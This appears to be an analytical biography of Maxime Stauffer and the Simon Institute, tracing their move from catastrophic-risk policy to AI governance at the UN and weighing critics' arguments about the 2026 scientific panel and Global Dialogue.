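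In 2023 the founders and their partners made several policy recommendations, although in 2021 the founders had planned to make none for the foreseeable future. They advised researchers to concentrate on hazards that could escalate, study how the effects of Ebola and COVID-19 spread, and look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could slow or stop a growing disaster. They advised governments to cooperate with each other and with companies, help countries with less capacity, add steps against escalation to existing emergency plans, and test those plans regularly.

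The most useful recommendation is that central parts of government, rather than disaster agencies, should handle these risks, since an agency that manages floods cannot set nuclear policy. The other recommendations are too general to act on directly. The report does not name a circuit breaker, propose a budget or specify which body should act first.

They also claim that planning for realistic worst cases improves resilience to all disasters, including the most likely ones. That is plausible for grain reserves and hospital capacity, but a poor country that floods every year might save more lives with better drainage than with plans for a volcanic winter. The report offers no evidence on how to weigh the two.

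### The 2025 literature review

In May 2025, Sundaram and Mani, the two Cambridge co-authors, published *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* through their university's repository. UNDRR and the International Science Council had commissioned it as background for the 2023 report. It is presumably the literature review that the institute paid for, with later material added. Sundaram and Mani thank Stauffer for his support.

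The review shows that which events count as global catastrophes depends heavily on the threshold. An older and widely used definition sets it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, which COVID-19 would meet on the higher estimates of its death toll. The 10% threshold would include the Black Death but exclude even the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed at most about 5.4% of the world's population.

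Sundaram and Mani also searched English-language publications on these risks and found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the literature and authors in Africa for 1.1%. This concentration matters for a UN report that claims to identify dangers to everyone, although the survey drew on a wider range of regions.

They find that states mostly deal with one hazard at a time, and rarely with the vulnerabilities that turn a hazard into a catastrophe. Asteroids are an encouraging exception to the general lack of coordination. Astronomers discovered one in late 2024 and soon estimated that it had a more than 1% chance of hitting Earth. An international warning network shared information with governments and organised further observations, which ruled out the danger by April 2025. AI has no comparable system. Sundaram and Mani cite seven proposed models for international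 AI institutions, ranging from bodies that build scientific consensus to bodies that enforce restrictions. The institute later worked on the consensus-building kind at the UN.

### Narrowing the work to AI

The institute narrowed its focus to AI governance in 2023, apparently over several months. Its January workshop, "Future-proofing the Multilateral System", covered biotechnology, forecasting and technical standards as well as AI. In September it held another workshop, on frontier technologies, with the UN Futures Lab Network. As late as November, *Existential threats beyond the bomb* (Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest, 2023) discussed robotics and synthetic biology alongside AI.

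Digital Watch says one reason for the change was that the institute recognised AI as "one of the most consequential technologies of our time". The EA Forum's entry on the institute uses almost the same words. This is a reason to work on AI, but it does not explain why the institute stopped working on other risks. The thematic study had also treated biotechnology as a major concern, and *Hazards with Escalation Potential* had recommended preparing for a wide range of risks through their common traits.

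That report does offer an argument for the choice, since better governance of AI could reduce several dangers if AI makes wars, pandemics and cyberattacks worse. Better climate governance could do the same, but climate change already had a UN convention and an intergovernmental scientific panel. AI had neither, so a small organisation could reasonably expect to make more difference there. The founders had used similar reasoning when they chose Geneva, but neither account of the narrowing to AI includes it.

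## Work and public arguments on AI at the United Nations, 2024–2026

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. Its section on AI proposed a scientific panel to assess AI for all governments, and a Global Dialogue where governments could discuss how to govern it. The institute commented on drafts of the Compact, recommended how to design both bodies and trained diplomats in the subject. Stauffer argued publicly that the UN was the right place to assess AI and discuss its governance.

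### Drafts, designs and training

The institute made its first submission, apparently in 2023, before the drafting began in earnest. In *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, it urged states to concentrate on foundation models, the large AI systems that developers adapt to many uses. Its staff had held three workshops, read other organisations' submissions and consulted the main groups involved. They chose this focus because, they argued, nobody could yet reliably make these systems follow human values, and that would not change without more research into how the systems work internally.

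Member states had a first full draft, the "zero draft", by April 2024, and the institute wrote a seven-page response to it. Sebastian Schmidt (2024) summarised the response for other members of the effective altruism movement in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. He called the response excellent and used its figures to explain the proposed new bodies. His praise shows that the institute could explain a UN negotiation to outsiders, but not that the negotiators used its comments.

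According to Digital Watch, the institute also responded to other versions of the text. In 2025 it wrote a report on how to structure the panel and the Dialogue, and ran workshops to support the negotiations. Its training included a three-part briefing series for countries' missions to the UN in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and live demonstrations of AI systems. Some briefings covered narrower subjects, such as compute governance (controlling AI through the chips and data centres it needs). The institute also advises individual officials in private.

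This continues the founders' early preference for working quietly with officials. It also makes their influence hard to measure, because private advice leaves no public record and a diplomat who attended a briefing might have taken the same position without it.

Digital Watch credits all of this to the institute and does not name Stauffer. Manifund describes him and Seifert as jointly developing the strategy and designing the programmes. He therefore shares responsibility for the direction of the work, but may not have written any of the documents.

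### The 2024 paper on scientific assessment

Stauffer co-authored one detailed proposal for the panel with Seifert and 22 others. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) considers how the world could reach scientific agreement on the dangers of AI. It came out of a July workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford. According to the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so the text is only a rough guide to Stauffer's own views.

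The UN's advisory body on AI had already recommended a panel, and drafts of the Compact included one, but what kind of panel it should be was still undecided. An international report on advanced AI already existed. The British government had commissioned it in November 2023 with support from 28 countries and the EU, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work. Pouget and colleagues admired how much it had achieved in a short time. But it covered only the risks of general-purpose systems, most of the countries involved were rich, and Britain had set the procedure alone.

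They argued that no single body could fix all these problems, because the remedies conflict. Governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to shape, but involving them slows the work and lets them soften the conclusions. A broad report would interest countries more worried about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers, but would give less attention to the most advanced systems. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects quality but excludes much of the newest evidence, which companies keep private.

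Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. One would be a UN report that governments and scientists produced together over several years, like the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries need line-by-line approval from 195 governments. Independent scientists would write the other every year, solely on the risks of advanced AI. Possible hosts for it were the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries) and the International Science Council. They advised against a UN process led purely by scientists because it might dilute the treatment of risk and still lack the legitimacy of involving governments.

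### His position in 2026

The Simon Institute's *Committee members and authorized representatives*, a chart last updated in March 2026, lists Stauffer and Seifert as co-directors. International Gender Champions, a network of leaders who make commitments on gender equality, calls him co-CEO on its page *Maxime Stauffer*, as does the introduction to an interview posted that same month. The two titles appear to describe the same job. His gender equality commitments include a transparent pay policy and feedback for the strongest candidates the institute turns down.

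The institute is legally an association. Both co-directors, who are also founders, may represent it and sit on its governing committee as advisers without a vote. The voting members are Naomi Nederlof (president), Adyasha Dash (vice-chair) and William Esposito (treasurer), none of whom belonged to the six-member board of 2021.

### The Fudan interview

The fullest statement of Stauffer's views on AI is in *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (Xiao, 2026). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai posted the interview on 25 March 2026, but it took place in 2025, since Stauffer says in it that states adopted the 2024 Compact "last year".

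He argues that AI is neither safe nor equal, and that governing it requires three foundations:

- **Science:** a body that tracks the technology and gives governments, companies and civil society a shared basis for decisions. He compares the UN panel to the IPCC.
- **Safety:** a worldwide regime with a way to verify that developers follow safety protocols. He says that no reliable system for this exists, although people could misuse AI or lose control of it.
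- **Access:** ways to share the value that AI creates, which would otherwise go to a few, and longer-term investment in poorer countries' digital infrastructure, energy and education.

The safety proposal is the most ambitious and least developed. Stauffer does not explain who would inspect AI developers, what the inspectors would examine or what would happen if a company or government refused.

Stauffer prefers the UN because richer countries have driven most earlier efforts, including the British safety summits, the G7's Hiroshima Process and the OECD's work on AI. He argues that these cannot create a universal and fair system, and that the UN offers "a more legitimate and representative path". His description of the earlier efforts is accurate, but a representative body can still be ineffective. He concedes that most UN members have no tradition of governing advanced technology and that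 the mechanisms for carrying out the Compact are weak. The 2024 paper was also more favourable to the alternatives. It described the OECD as a plausible host for the second report and supported continuing the British-led process until something replaced it. The two positions are compatible if the UN provides legitimacy while smaller groups act more quickly. Stauffer comes close to this view at the end of the interview, where he allows for progress through small groups of states and bilateral talks.

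Stauffer says open models, which developers release for anyone to use and modify, spread the benefits of AI more widely. He would still keep some models closed, particularly those that could help someone make biological weapons or commit terrorism. He asks for more precision about which models should stay closed, but doesn't propose a test or say who would apply it.

That omission affects his argument about poorer countries. He sees three risks for them: the gap between countries that can build advanced models and those that cannot will grow, the benefits of locally built AI in countries such as Egypt or Kenya may go to the elite, and most poorer countries will have to rely on systems from the leading powers, which could also spread unsafe models. Open models are one of the few ways to reduce this dependence, so every restriction on them harms the countries he wants to help. A restriction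 may still be right for a model that makes a pathogen easier to build, but someone has to weigh that danger against the harm to poorer countries, and countries without frontier models have reason to distrust a decision made by those that have them.

He is more persuasive about "capacity building", the UN's term for helping countries develop skills and institutions. He points out that a country benefits from better internet connections with or without AI, so such projects do not address the new danger of being permanently excluded from AI's benefits. He adds that nobody has seriously estimated the costs, which makes it hard to attract private money.

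Two of his factual claims need caution. He says that the rules on official development assistance mostly exclude digital infrastructure and AI, so institutions like the World Bank and Chinese development banks cannot fund AI projects. This conclusion looks wrong, because OECD donor countries use the category to count their aid, not to determine what development banks may lend for. China is not one of the donors that set the rules, and the World Bank has long lent money for digital networks. A wider definition might still encourage donors to give more. He also says that only about 2% of the UN system's publications concern science and technology. He gives no source, and the figure would depend heavily on what counts as a publication and whether it includes specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union.

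### Two arguments that the UN route will fail

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, rejects the idea that states can agree on meaningful rules before powerful AI arrives. Most frontier developers are American, he argues, so an agreement without the United States would achieve little. But the United States can regulate its own companies alone, and a treaty would give it nothing it wants from other countries on AI. China cannot lead instead, because countries that need American chips and models would be afraid to follow. Verification is especially risky for both powers, because inspectors might need access to model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system), which both governments increasingly treat as strategic secrets.

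Timing makes this worse, because governments disagree about how important AI is and many will change their minds during a long negotiation. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation about consumer markets. Once AI became politically prominent, leaders reopened compromises that their officials had already reached, and the law almost failed.

He expects narrow agreements that follow a shock or a change in incentives. His example is the naval treaty of 1922, which states signed only when Britain could no longer afford an arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. To prepare, he wants officials outside the great powers, in countries such as Switzerland and India, to understand AI better, and simple proposals to be ready for a crisis meeting. The institute's training for diplomats helps officials understand AI. His objections therefore apply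 much more strongly to the verification regime Stauffer wants than to most of the institute's daily work.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis, such as a financial failure or loss of control over an AI system, makes inaction too damaging. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19, and found that governments respond best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving national AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, and setting up back-channels between rivals. Three cases cannot show how often crises lead to good rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises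 have not reliably done so.

Stauffer has reason to take this seriously, because in his own 2022 model of policy change, opinion shifted suddenly across the network only after an outside event. But the finding about existing institutions also supports his position. If a crisis makes policy change possible, governments will need a source of evidence they already trust, and a UN panel that had published reports for several years could be that source. This may be the best defence of working through the UN, although he does not make it in the interview.

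Stauffer does defend dialogue. He says countries increasingly reserve it for those they already agree with, though they need it most where trust is low. A government that misreads a rival's intentions may respond with sanctions or worse, and he thinks more openness about technical and strategic plans would prevent some of these mistakes. He refuses to call the 2024 talks between China and the United States in Geneva a failure, despite their limited results. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks discussion is pointless, but it does not answer Leicht on verification. Rivals can exchange information without trusting each other, but they may not let each other inspect their laboratories. Stauffer's final argument, that the alternative to cooperation is "far worse", is a reason to want an agreement but does not make one more likely.

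A further difficulty is that companies, not states, build the most advanced AI systems. Foreign Policy's *World's Toughest Job* (2026), a podcast series about the next UN secretary-general, discussed this on 2 June 2026 in the episode "Does the UN Have a Seat at the AI Table?". The producers recall that the first secretary-general, Trygve Lie, could negotiate with governments over nuclear arms. They contrast this with 2026, when an AI company decided that its new model was too dangerous to release, so one chief executive in effect made a decision for the whole world. The Center on International Cooperation's *ReGroup* quotes the modest case for the UN made by Nur Laiq, a guest on the episode. Laiq thinks the secretary-general can look for overlapping interests among smaller groups without waiting for all 193 states to agree, and can work with technology companies if strict conflict-of-interest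 rules prevent them from capturing the process.

### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 in New York. Secretary-General Guterres told its 40 experts that they had a huge responsibility, as UN News reported in *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. According to the United Nations, members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. In their *Preliminary Report* (2026), they describe their mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, and aim to record disagreement as well as consensus.

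This process is closer to the scientist-led one that Pouget and colleagues had advised against than to the IPCC, which Stauffer used as a comparison in the interview. The panel published its first report within about four months, while the IPCC typically takes five to seven years. Bengio's role also gives the UN an expert from the earlier British-led report, as the 2024 paper had suggested. But governments have had less influence on the findings and may find them easier to ignore.

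The report supports Stauffer's concern about safety. According to The Next Web's summary (2026), more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines exist, but they are fragmented and few have been tested to see whether they work. Companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products. The panel called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, but it cannot set or enforce rules.

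The panel's independence has come into question. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The panel's criticism of company-run testing does little to help those firms. Still, a body meant to give every government a shared set of facts can become less useful if enough governments suspect its motives.

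El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. No earlier initiative that Stauffer criticised had comparable reach, and the number of ministers suggests that governments now pay more attention to AI than Leicht feared.

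Stauffer had described the Dialogue as a place to negotiate universal norms, but the United Nations (2026) presented it as a forum for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. It ended with a summary by the co-chairs, who reported calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills in developing countries. These calls were not commitments, and advanced chips and AI capabilities are still concentrated in the United States and China, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) noted a month later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving further apart.

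The political obstacle was clear at the UN General Assembly in September. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, reported that President Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI. China's ambassador called for cooperation. Developing countries also disagreed with one another. Bangladesh's prime minister warned of an "artificial intelligence divide", while Nigeria's vice president objected to surrendering his country's technological future "to paranoia".

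That same week, Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to continue a dialogue on AI and to open a channel to discuss serious AI security incidents. The agreement is narrow and bilateral, much as Leicht would have predicted, and it resembles the back-channels that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. It also supports Stauffer's view that rivals can have useful talks even when they distrust each other, but the two leaders reached it outside the UN, and it does not provide for inspections.

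New co-chairs have begun planning the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to organise it around the panel's findings, which would tie the discussion more closely to evidence. Geneva will host a separate world AI summit on 21 and 22 June, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).
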